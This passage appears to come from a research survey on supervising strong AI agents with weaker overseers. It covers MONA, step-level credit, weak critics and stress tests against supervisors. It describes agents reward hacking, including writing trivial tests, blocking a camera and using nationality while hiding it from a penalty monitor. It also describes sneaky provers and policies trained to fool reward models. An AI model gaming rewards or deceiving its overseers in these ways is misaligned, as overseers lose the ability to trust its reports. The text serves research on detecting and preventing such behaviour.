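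Farquhar and colleagues formalise the argument with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts for that action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, because no later reward counts for the action. The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from the training objective.

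The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to make a bad step look good to the supervisor, and it doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. An agent could carry one out by chance if the supervisor happened to approve every step, or pursue one because of goals it acquired elsewhere in training.

In a second result directly relevant to weak supervision, the approval for each action equals the return that the supervisor's own policy would earn from the next state onwards. The trained agent then earns at least as much as that policy, and can earn more, so its PGR measured by the environment's reward is at least zero. This requires the supervisor to know those returns exactly, but a real weak supervisor could only estimate them.

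### Two tasks for language models

The first environment was test-driven coding. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten test cases, and wrote code to pass them. A frozen copy of the same model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The code earned a reward for the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Held-out tests provided the true score. The model already solved such problems well, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

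Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether training passed the second reward back to the first step. After about 500 training steps, the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning were writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one agent tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on the held-out tests. The MONA agents had lower measured rewards but did better on the held-out tests. Ten runs of each method showed the same contrast.

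Reading the agent's tests would have raised suspicion before the reward curves did. After 300 to 400 training steps, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still wrote correct code for capitalising words, but nearly all its tests used a single word. A MONA agent also tested whole sentences and edge cases.

In the second environment, the agent summarised a synthetic loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The agent was not allowed to base its decision on nationality, and a frozen copy of the model penalised any mention of it in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The agent received +1 for matching the rewarded decision and −1 for a mismatch, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3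 = 0.4.

The MONA agents earned about that much, and the agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning earned more. The average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, but the MONA agents' reward did not change. Nationality was therefore driving the ordinary agents' decisions, which the penalty alone would not have revealed. A separate check found that the hack needed only one step early in training but depended on both steps later.

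In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and the results hardly changed, so the monitor probably mattered little. The loan task is therefore good evidence about passing rewards back, but weak evidence about whether the supervisor's step scores help.

Ordinary training doesn't always produce a multi-step hack. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried to coordinate but settled on normal bidding, and agents trained with MONA also bid normally. The researchers suspect the training set-up was the cause and treat the result as inconclusive.

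### The camera gridworld and the optimisation horizon

Both language-model tasks had only two steps. To study longer ones, the researchers used a 4-by-4 gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera, in which an attempt lasts up to 50 steps. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, and the attempt ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect 2 points. The true score gives +1 for the first box and −1 for the second.

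The researchers computed the ideal policy and used its expected future true score as the approval, sometimes adding random noise to imitate a supervisor with poor foresight. They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which training passes rewards back. Pure MONA has a horizon of one.

With accurate approval and a horizon of one, the agent pushed in a single box, but with long horizons it blocked the camera. Noisy approval made the agent fail more often at short horizons, but even with a lot of noise, it did the task well without hacking at some intermediate horizon. But finding that horizon requires the true score, which a weak supervisor doesn't have. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons were safe because the hack took longer. Developers wouldn't normally know how long the shortest hack is either.

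With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task but hacked less than with very noisy approval, so a supervisor with bad enough foresight can be worse than no supervisor.

Another experiment tested whether MONA changes agents' incentives or works only because they never come across the hack. The researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch.

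### Why approval must not depend on the outcome

In the loan task, the researchers tried to improve the weak supervisor's foresight by replacing the judge's approval with the result of a trial run. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training still covered only one step at a time, but the agents soon learned to write summaries that made the frozen model's decisions depend on nationality. The method removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its own later step, but the agent could exploit the frozen model instead.

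In the diagram, the approval had restored the path from the action, through its consequences, to a reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude several popular methods that generate step scores automatically from outcomes. They rank six ways to construct approval, from safest to least safe.

| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the supervisor finish the task itself | Rules out anything the supervisor couldn't carry out |
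| The supervisor's prediction of how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Rules out steps whose value the supervisor can't foresee |
| The prediction of a more capable forecaster | The forecaster may foresee a hack and count its reward as success |
| A trial run that the supervisor completes | The agent can nudge the supervisor into completing a hack |
| A simulated run that the agent completes | Keeps nearly all the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning |
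| The real outcome | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Only a few points on this scale have been tried, so the order rests mostly on argument. It conflicts with what one might conclude from the shopping chatbots of Liang and colleagues, which gave better advice when evaluators saw a simulated outcome before giving feedback. The two can both be right, because seeing the outcome exposes a false claim made in one reply, which is a single-step hack, but also rewards the agent for arranging outcomes that only look good. Feedback given in hindsight is probably safer when the agent has little influence over how the outcome appears, and more dangerous when the agent can alter the test machine, as the invoice agent can.

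### Costs, replication and objections

Agents trained with MONA normally get less measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way, because MONA doesn't maximise total reward. When the reward is accurate, this means they do worse at the task. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. A supervisor approving moves one at a time would probably have discouraged it. A MONA agent's long-range planning has to come mainly from the supervisor, so the agent will plan ahead poorly if the supervisor does.

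MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the agent could still have written code that recognised each test and returned a stored answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the supervisor to judge accurately, and nobody yet knows how small that is for a very capable agent. Approval is itself a proxy reward, so long training on it could also cause the over-optimisation described in the previous section. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

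They also acknowledge an older objection by the researcher Richard Ngo that a model can learn to plan within its own reasoning even if training never rewards it for later steps, and might therefore still pursue long strategies. None of the three environments tests this.

There is little independent evidence. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) repackaged the gridworld code and checked the saved results that came with it. In those results, the agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of attempts by the end of ordinary training, while by the end of MONA training it hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. This check confirms what the original runs produced, but it isn't a new training run.

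Heath ran new experiments with learned approval in place of the computed ideal. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the reward was the first probability minus the second. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of attempts. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. An agent that usually fails has little chance to hack, so the result provides almost no evidence about safety. The design also needs examples of hacking to train the hack classifier, whereas the appeal of MONA is that nobody has to recognise the hack.

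### Crediting the steps of a coding agent

*RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied step rewards on realistic long tasks. The agent, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, repaired software in up to 150 tool turns. Such agents often notice a failure and write a sensible diagnosis, then carry on as before. The researchers wanted separate rewards for noticing the problem in time, diagnosing it correctly, and acting on the diagnosis.

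A smaller "teacher" model reads the trajectory up to a given point, marks where a mistake has become visible, and provides a reference diagnosis. The agent first learns by imitating trajectories with such diagnoses inserted. During the reinforcement learning that follows, its decision to stop and reflect counts as valid if it falls within four turns of the teacher's mark. Its diagnosis must agree with the teacher's and cite evidence already in the log. Its correction must fix at least one failing test without breaking others, and a judge model must attribute the fix to the diagnosis.

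These labels don't add any reward. They only decide whether a part of the recovery shares in the credit or blame for the whole attempt. With two successes in eight attempts, as in the first invoice example, the figures before rescaling are:

| | Attempt succeeded | Attempt failed |
|---|---|---|
| Step judged valid | +0.75 | 0 |
| Step judged invalid | 0 | −0.25 |

All other actions receive the usual +0.75 or −0.25. This limits the damage a weak judge can do, because its approval cannot earn a positive reward for any action in a failed attempt. But it does not protect against multi-step reward hacking. If the altered time zone makes the tests pass, action 23 still receives +0.75. MONA is meant for cases like this, where the outcome reward is unsound, while RIPPLE addresses credit assignment when the reward is sound.

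The trained agent scored an average of 4.8 points higher than the original model across four benchmarks. Its score rose from 50.8 to 57.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and from 74.6 to 75.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, though the interval for the Verified gain includes zero. The average gain is about half as large when measured against an agent that had the same initial training and then learned from outcomes alone. The table compares several ways of assigning credit after that same initial training. The three named alternatives are the team's own adaptations, so the original methods might do better or worse.

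| Credit rule | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 54.5 |
| Extra weight on pivotal states | 55.3 |
| Reward passed back from later turns (MURPHY-style) | 55.7 |
| Learned self-critique (ICRL-style) | 56.0 |
| RIPPLE's labels, applied to random blocks of text | 54.9 |
| RIPPLE's labels, shuffled among the three parts | 55.2 |
| RIPPLE | 57.3 |

The last three rows show that the labels must be assigned to the right steps. However, the differences are small, and the audits described earlier found that roughly a quarter of this benchmark's tasks are faulty.

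A wrong step judgement can be worse than none. Xu and colleagues restarted the agent from the same saved states and changed only the diagnosis in its log. The agent recovered in 62.9 per cent of cases with its own diagnosis, 39.8 per cent with none, and 25.6 per cent with a fluent but misleading one. During training, however, randomly reversing 20 per cent of the step labels lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro by only 1.2 points. The tests still determined the overall reward, and a policy cannot learn to trigger random errors.

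### Judging so far and judging in hindsight

The same study measured how much less accurate a step-level supervisor is when it can't see later steps. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real problems found with the share of flagged problems that were real. A teacher that read each trajectory in order, without seeing later steps, scored 0.84 at locating the points where mistakes became visible. With the complete trajectory, the score was 0.90. A third version scored 0.86 by judging from the trajectory so far, but only at points that another process had chosen using the full trajectory. The researchers prepared the training data with this third method.

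Giving up hindsight thus does fairly little harm here, which is encouraging for methods like MONA that forbid it. But the audit tested when a mistake could first be noticed, whereas approval requires predicting how useful an action will be, which is harder. The training data also excluded mistakes that only later events revealed. If the audit used the same filter, it understates the value of hindsight.

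The training helped most when the log held enough evidence to identify the cause and the damage was still reversible. In those cases, the trained agent's success rate was 20.4 percentage points higher than the original model's. When either condition failed, the gain was 1.7 to 5.8 points. Step-level supervision cannot make up for missing evidence, as the theory of partial observation would predict.

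### Whether these supervisors were weaker than the agent

| Experiment | Who judged the steps | Weaker than the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| MONA, coding and loans | A frozen copy of the agent's model, asked a narrow question | No, it was limited by its instructions |
| MONA, gridworld | The computed value of the ideal policy, with or without noise | No, it knew the best behaviour |
| Heath, gridworld | Two simple classifiers | Simpler, but trained on labelled hacks |
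| RIPPLE | A "lightweight" teacher, other frozen models and software tests | Perhaps, but the size is not stated and the tests set the reward |

None of these experiments cleanly tests weak-to-strong supervision. MONA's coding task comes closest, because its supervisor ignores coverage, a flaw similar to one a weaker model might have. But the researchers chose that flaw, and a small model would make many other mistakes, some of which the agent could exploit in a single step.

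Researchers could turn the coding task into such a test by replacing the judge with models of several smaller sizes and keeping the held-out tests as the true score. They would use each judge to train two agents, one with the second reward passed back and one without it (the MONA agent). If the MONA agents' advantage shrank as the judge got smaller, the likely cause would be poor foresight or single-step hacking, and reading the tests that the judge scored too highly would help show which.

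## Experiments with weak models as critics and advisers

A step reward measures how good an action was, but a written comment can also suggest what to do instead. Writing a useful comment also requires less of a weak supervisor than labeling does. A small model has to know whether the invoice agent's patch works to label it correctly, but as a critic it may only have to suggest checking what happens at midnight, because the strong agent can work out the rest.

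Suppose only 40 per cent of the small model's comments are right. Yes-or-no labels with that accuracy would be worse than guessing. But if the agent acts on 90 per cent of the right comments and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, then out of 100 comments it follows 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so three-quarters of the comments it follows are right. This depends on the agent recognising bad advice. If it followed every comment, only 40 per cent of the advice it followed would be right. If it learned to maximise the critic's approval, the comments would become a proxy reward again.

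Ye and Benton converted written feedback into rewards, and other researchers have given critiques to human judges. In the experiments below, the strong model itself reads the comments or learns from them.

### Answer, critique and revision

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, first tested critiques without any training. A strong model answers a question, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. A 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model on GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit). On 60 competition mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model criticised an 8-billion-parameter one. The table gives the percentage solved. With 16 attempts, a question counts as solved if any of the final answers is correct.

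| | One attempt, no critic | One attempt, weak critic | 16 attempts, no critic | 16 attempts, weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The mathematics critic was weaker, solving only 40 per cent of the problems itself. But its help raised the single-attempt score by only two problems out of 60. The 16-attempt scores on GPQA are also hard to interpret, because anything that makes the answers more varied raises the scores. Sixteen random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 99 per cent of the time.

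Each attempt with a critic also uses more computation, because the strong model writes two answers. Eight attempts with a critic therefore use at least as much computation as 16 without one. In that comparison, the critic still helps a lot on IFEval (88.1 per cent against 77.8), slightly on GPQA (86.4 against 83.8) and not at all on the mathematics problems (85.0 against 86.7).

To test the effect of misleading critiques, Jin and colleagues took one critique per question and had the strong model use it to revise all 16 initial answers. Where possible, the "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" was one that had done the reverse. On GPQA, the strong model scored 92.4 per cent with the best critiques, 87.4 with random ones and 83.3 with the worst, which is about the same as with no critic. The strong model evidently accepted some of the bad advice.

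On IFEval, the strong model scored 88.0 per cent even with the worst critiques, ten points higher than with no critique. Some of these critiques may have been harmless, because many questions probably had no example of a critique that ruined a good answer. Still, the result suggests that much of the gain on IFEval came from the chance to revise. Jin and colleagues did not test the strong model revising without a critique, which would have shown how much of the gain came from revision alone.

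### Training the strong model on critiques

The team then trained the strong model to work without the critic. In each round, the strong model writes eight answers per question, the weak model criticises them, and the strong model revises them. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

For each critique that passes, the researchers go through the original answer token by token. Let q<sub>t</sub> be the probabilities that a frozen copy of the strong model gives for token *t* when it can see the critique, and p<sub>t</sub> the probabilities that the model in training gives without it. Training minimises

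KL(p<sub>1</sub> ‖ q<sub>1</sub>) + KL(p<sub>2</sub> ‖ q<sub>2</sub>) + … + KL(p<sub>T</sub> ‖ q<sub>T</sub>)

The strong model thus learns to behave as if it had received the critique, even when it hasn't. In the next round, the updated model makes different mistakes, and the weak model critiques those.

On IFEval, the average accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent and was still at that level when training ended. Results on the science questions were much less stable. A 4-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent after six rounds, but had fallen to 39.3 after ten. The higher figure comes from choosing the best round on the same 121 questions used to measure accuracy. The final gain of about 1 point is well within the noise for 121 questions.

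The correct answers also determined which critiques the model learned from, so much of the supervision came from ground truth, as it did with Ye and colleagues' trees. Jin and colleagues present critiques as an alternative to unreliable weak labels, but they did not train a strong model on weak labels, so the gain from using critiques instead is unknown. They also did not train a ceiling model, so PGR cannot be calculated.

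Each of these tasks calls for a single answer. A critic of the invoice agent would have to find the important one among 40 actions, and a comment made after the agent has deleted a file may come too late to help.

### Small models that direct larger ones

A weak model can also instruct a stronger one before it starts a task. In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write workflows, short programs that call a stronger model one or more times to answer a question. In one workflow for mathematics problems in several languages, the stronger model translates the problem into English and writes several programs to solve it, and the workflow takes a majority vote on their results.

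The small model writes a workflow, receives its accuracy on a set of validation questions and some examples of errors, and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Its reward is 1 if the new workflow beats all earlier ones, 0.5 if it beats only the previous one, and 0 otherwise. With GPT-4o-mini answering the questions, the small model's workflows scored 76.6 per cent on a set of hard arithmetic problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.6 per cent without it and 52.5 per cent for the best competing method. On GPQA, the scores were 45.9, 39.8 and 42.0 per cent respectively.

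The validation questions have known answers, so the reward comes from ground truth. Only the small model is trained, and it never has to judge work that it cannot check. The study therefore shows that a small model can learn to bring out abilities in a larger one, but it doesn't test weak supervision. A test of weak supervision could base the reward on the small model's own verdicts instead of validation accuracy, and use the correct answers only for the final score.

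The same applies to *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), although one of its tasks is much closer to the invoice example. In that task, a small model advised a coding agent every five steps while the agent repaired faults in a Python project. The adviser's training reward depended on whether the repair was correct and how few steps it took. The table gives results on 49 test faults with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

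| | Faults repaired | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 61.2% | 19.1 |
| With an untrained adviser | 52.6% | 13.7 |
| With a trained adviser | 61.2% | 14.4 |

The trained adviser saved time but did not help the agent repair more faults. Without further training, it also reduced the steps taken by the stronger Gemini 3 Pro from 31.7 to 26.3. The untrained adviser made the agent finish sooner but fail more often. On tax calculations, an untrained adviser lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini from 64.8 to 52.0 per cent, while a trained one raised it to 76.8 per cent. A small model's advice can therefore reduce an agent's performance until the small model has been trained using the true score.

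Asawa and colleagues also compared advice with training the larger model directly. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.2 alone, 39.0 with a trained 3-billion-parameter adviser, and 42.4 when it was trained with reinforcement learning instead. Both methods used the true reward, and advice achieved about 70 per cent of the gain from direct training. An adviser trained on a weak reward would probably achieve less.

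### Comments during the task and after it

A comment during a long task can stop a mistake before it spreads, but it can also derail an agent that was doing well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the effect on the success rate as

change = p·r − (1 − p)·d

where *p* is the agent's failure rate without comments, *r* is the share of those failures that the comments rescue, and *d* is the share of successes that they ruin. If the invoice agent fails 30 per cent of the time, and comments rescue a quarter of its failures but ruin a fifth of its successes, its success rate falls by 6.5 points. With the same *r* and *d*, comments help only an agent that fails more than 44 per cent of the time.

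Their critic was a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on past outcomes to predict failure. On new tasks from the same sources, it rated a random example from a failed attempt as riskier than one from a successful attempt 94 per cent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required several searches, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64 per cent to between 35 and 39 per cent, and Qwen-3-8B's from 57 per cent to between 50 and 55 per cent. They helped Qwen-3-8B only on household tasks, where it nearly always failed, raising its success rate from 5.8 per cent to at most 8.6 per cent.

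The critic's accuracy made little difference. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 49 per cent of the search questions when its actions were undone at random, as often as the critic undid them, compared with 51 per cent with the critic at the same setting. Nearly all the harm on these questions came from interruptions in the first two steps. The critic's warnings were generic, but specific explanations were not reliably better. When the agent's own model wrote specific explanations, success rose from 50 to 54 per cent for Qwen-3-8B and fell from 37 to 25 per cent for MiniMax-M2.1.

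Asking for comments only when the agent is unsure may avoid some of this harm. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026), the system consults a critic when the agent's probabilities are spread over many actions or nearly tied between the top two. A 7-billion-parameter agent with a 3-billion-parameter critic did about as well as a 14-billion-parameter agent with no critic. But the system also retrained the smaller agent on its successful attempts, using the environment's success signal to select them. The agent carried out any valid action the critic suggested, so it could not reject bad advice.

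Judging attempts only after they finish avoids interruptions. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that a perfect critic that interrupted only attempts bound to fail would add 4 to 8 points on the search questions. Perfect choice between two finished attempts would add 7 to 11, but it requires running the task twice. *SWE-RM* (2025) shows that imperfect choice can also help. Its reward model, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, raised the score of Qwen3-Coder-Max on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0 to 74.6 per cent by choosing among finished repairs. The smaller model here is a judge rather than a critic. *SWE-RM* also reports that two judges that choose about equally well can give very different results when used for training.

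Comments written after the task can also become training material. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a critic mark each wrong action in an agent's trajectory, explain the mistake and give a correction. Training on both the explanations and the corrections beat training on the corrections alone by an average of 8.4 points in online shopping and customer service. Explanations alone also worked better than corrections alone. However, the critic was at least as strong as the agents and was given reference solutions, advantages that a weak critic would not have. Without the reference solutions, results in customer service were 7.5 points lower on average, though still better than before training.

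In some studies, a weaker, trusted model monitors a stronger agent. These studies share the weak-to-strong structure, but they measure how much bad behaviour the monitor detects rather than how much performance is recovered through training.

### Whether the critic or the extra step helps

A strong model that revises its work gets a second chance at the task and might have improved without any critic. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, found large effects of this kind when a strong model reviewed a weak model's draft. On GPQA Diamond, one weak model scored 33.3 per cent, and a strong model that reviewed its answers scored 87.4. The strong model scored 89.9 when it answered without the draft, so its higher score after review does not show that the collaboration succeeded.

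On programming problems, they also gave the strong model an empty program to review instead of a real draft. This raised its accuracy by 26 points in one pair of models and 43 in the other, compared with solving the problems directly. Real drafts from the weak model gave worse results than the empty ones. Presenting the task as a review can therefore raise accuracy substantially even when the weak model contributes nothing.

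These experiments tested weak drafts, not weak critiques, so they do not prove that the objection holds for critics. The untrained advisers added the same extra step as the trained ones but lowered success, so the content of the advice clearly mattered. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection. Whether the objection applies to the critiques of Jin and colleagues is still open. The following conditions would settle that question if the strong model had the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation in each.

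| What the strong model receives | What a comparison with the weak critic would reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it starts again from scratch | Whether revising is better than a fresh attempt |
| A fixed request to check its work | Whether the critique adds anything to a second look |
| The weak critic's comment on a different task | Whether the comment has to be relevant |
| A critique it wrote itself | Whether a separate, weaker model is useful |
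| A critique from a model that knows the answer | How much a better critic could add |

The fixed request is the most important control and takes very little to run. If it improves results as much as the weak critic does, the gain comes from the strong model correcting itself. A training experiment should also apply the same filter to every condition, because keeping only correct revisions can improve a model even if the critiques are blank. A further run should let the weak critic decide which revisions to keep.

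## Stress tests with policies trained to exploit the supervisor

Weak supervision can look sound in an experiment because the agent never found its weaknesses. Suppose a supervisor approves 90 per cent of the invoice agent's patches after ordinary training, and hidden tests show that 80 per cent of them work. A more capable agent might later discover a kind of patch that wins approval without fixing anything. Researchers can look for such weaknesses in advance by training another agent that is rewarded when its patches win approval but fail the hidden tests. If the supervisor approves 88 per cent of this agent's patches and only 20 per cent work, the supervisor's scores barely distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

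Let L(s) be the lowest average true score that any policy could have while the supervisor still gives it an average of at least s. Nobody can calculate L(s), because that would mean checking every possible policy. But L(s) can be no higher than the true score of any exploiting policy that researchers train, so each one gives a measured lower bound on how wrong the supervisor can be. In this example, the bound is 68 points.

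Ordinary training often fails to reveal such errors. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, perhaps because Qwen 3 models don't transfer a tendency to hack from one problem to another. Testing models without further training has a similar limitation. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 frontier models worked on tasks that needed several tool operations, and exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a DeepSeek model. A rate of 0 is good news about the model, but it doesn't show that the checks would stop a model that tried to get past them.

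### Design choices

The simplest reward for an exploiting policy is

α · (proxy reward) − (1 − α) · (true score)

With α = 1, this is ordinary training. As α decreases, the policy learns to do worse at the task even when this loses more of the supervisor's approval. Runs at different values of α therefore show how far true performance can fall for a given loss of approval. Researchers can instead reward failure only when the supervisor's score is above a threshold.

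Test designers also have to decide what the policy knows about the supervisor. It might receive only scores, or also have the supervisor's instructions or a copy of the supervisor to query. More knowledge usually gives a tighter bound on how badly the supervisor can be exploited, but it may make the test harsher than anything the supervisor will face in use. A small training budget can make the test too lenient, since training may stop just before the policy finds an exploit.

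Confirming that a policy's work is actually bad is harder here than in an ordinary experiment, because the exploiting policy trains on the true score. It can therefore learn to produce good work that the true score wrongly fails, which would make the supervisor look worse than it is. A second source of true scores, kept out of training, guards against this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead builds detectable exploits into the task, so that a program can recognise when an agent has used one. Where no true score exists, researchers could train two policies to give contradictory answers that the supervisor approves, since at least one of the answers must be wrong.

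### Flawed overseers in a word game

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) used a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model received six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words guessed.

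The overseers were short programs with known flaws. A "negligent" overseer ignored two of the four bad words, so it often overrated clues. In some runs, the model earned extra reward in proportion to the gap between this overseer's score and a flawless overseer's, so the extra reward was zero when the two agreed. An earlier version of the extra reward, which was not always zero in that case, made training worse even with a flawless overseer.

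They compared three ways for the overseer to judge a clue: predicting the score directly, checking a list of target words that the model supplied, and checking objections from a critic trained alongside the model. They also replaced the language model with a search program that sampled clues and kept the ones with the highest reward. The table gives true scores under the negligent overseer.

| What the overseer judged | Language model, ordinary reward | Language model, rewarded for exploiting | Search program, ordinary reward | Search program, rewarded for exploiting |
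|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clue | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.16 | 1.12 |
| The list of targets | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| The critic's objections | 2.95 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.07 |

When the overseer judged clues directly, the average score it gave fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, while the true score fell by more than a third. After ordinary training, the overseer already overestimated the score by 1.44 points, and the extra incentive raised the overestimate to 2.27 points.

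The list of targets removed most of the problem when the language model was the attacker, but it gave no protection against the search program. The researchers think the search may have exploited noise in the guessing program. Each figure for the language model comes from a single training run.

A critic's objections protected the overseer from both attackers, but criticism is unusually reliable in this game. Each objection is a claim that one word is closer to the clue than another, which the overseer can check. An objection to a software patch can be persuasive but wrong. The critic did not protect against search when the overseer was biased to underrate how similar two of the bad words were to the clue. The overseer judged the objections with the same bias, and the true score fell from 2.25 to 1.16.

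### Provers and verifiers

The flaws in the word game did not change, but researchers can also train the supervisor on the attacks. In a prover–verifier game, a prover writes solutions and a verifier learns to judge them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues played this game in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. In the main runs, the verifier's pretraining used a thousandth as much compute as the prover's.

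In each round, the team first trained a verifier to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions by earlier provers. They then trained the prover to play either a "helpful" role, which rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or a "sneaky" role, which rewarded incorrect solutions that convinced it.

To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers and counted the steps until they succeeded. One kind of attack succeeded if at least 95 per cent of its answers were wrong and the verifier scored them as highly as the helpful prover's correct solutions. Attackers generally needed more steps with each round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three kinds of attack continued to succeed against the smaller verifiers until round 4.

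Much smaller verifiers made training unstable, and verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can predict the mistakes of a model like itself more easily, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result. If they are right, a weak supervisor that differs from its agent may be harder to exploit than a stronger one that resembles it.

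Contractors given 45 seconds per solution also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's deceptive solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. They became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but that prover still solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding this drop in performance by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into an easily checked form.

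Every verifier learned from correct answers, so the experiments test whether a small model trained on ground truth can resist attack. This is an easier problem than supervising work for which nobody has the answers.

### The difference between honest and deceptive scores

Training an exploiting policy is expensive, and simply instructing a model to deceive takes much less computation. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how much better an agent does with a judge when it argues for the truth:

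score difference = log p<sub>true</sub> − log p<sub>false</sub>

p<sub>true</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after an agent has argued for it, and p<sub>false</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after an agent has argued for the wrong answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29.

This measure exposes a problem with evaluating a method by its judge's accuracy. A judge that believes whatever the agent tells it would be right on most questions, because current models usually choose the correct answer by default. But its score difference would be zero, because it would score a lie as highly as the truth.

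The demonstration used 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and three stronger models as agents, some with a calculator. The published figures use a version of the measure equal to 2(p<sub>true</sub> − p<sub>false</sub>), which ranges from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone and 1.23 for the judge with one agent's argument. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the agent, scored 0.28 to 0.37. Asking questions apparently gave the agent more opportunity to mislead this judge.

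These results are averages over questions, and a trained policy would concentrate on whatever the judge got most wrong. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend measuring the worst cases in future. Their agents also argued for wrong answers only because they were prompted to, and training might well have made them better at deceiving the judge.

### Attacking reward models and then repairing them

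In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that a target reward model rated above average and another rated very low. During training, they used disagreement between the two models as a proxy for the true score. Afterwards, human judges and two large language models compared these answers with ordinary ones. An attack counted as successful if the target model scored the exploiting answer higher but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

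The table gives success rates in per cent. For the ordinary-training column, the team trained a policy on the target's scores for three times the duration that gave the best results.

| Target reward model | Ordinary training, human judges | Exploiting policy, human judges | Exploiting policy, DeepSeek-R1 | Exploiting policy, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
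| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24 | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18 | 79 | 76 | 82 |

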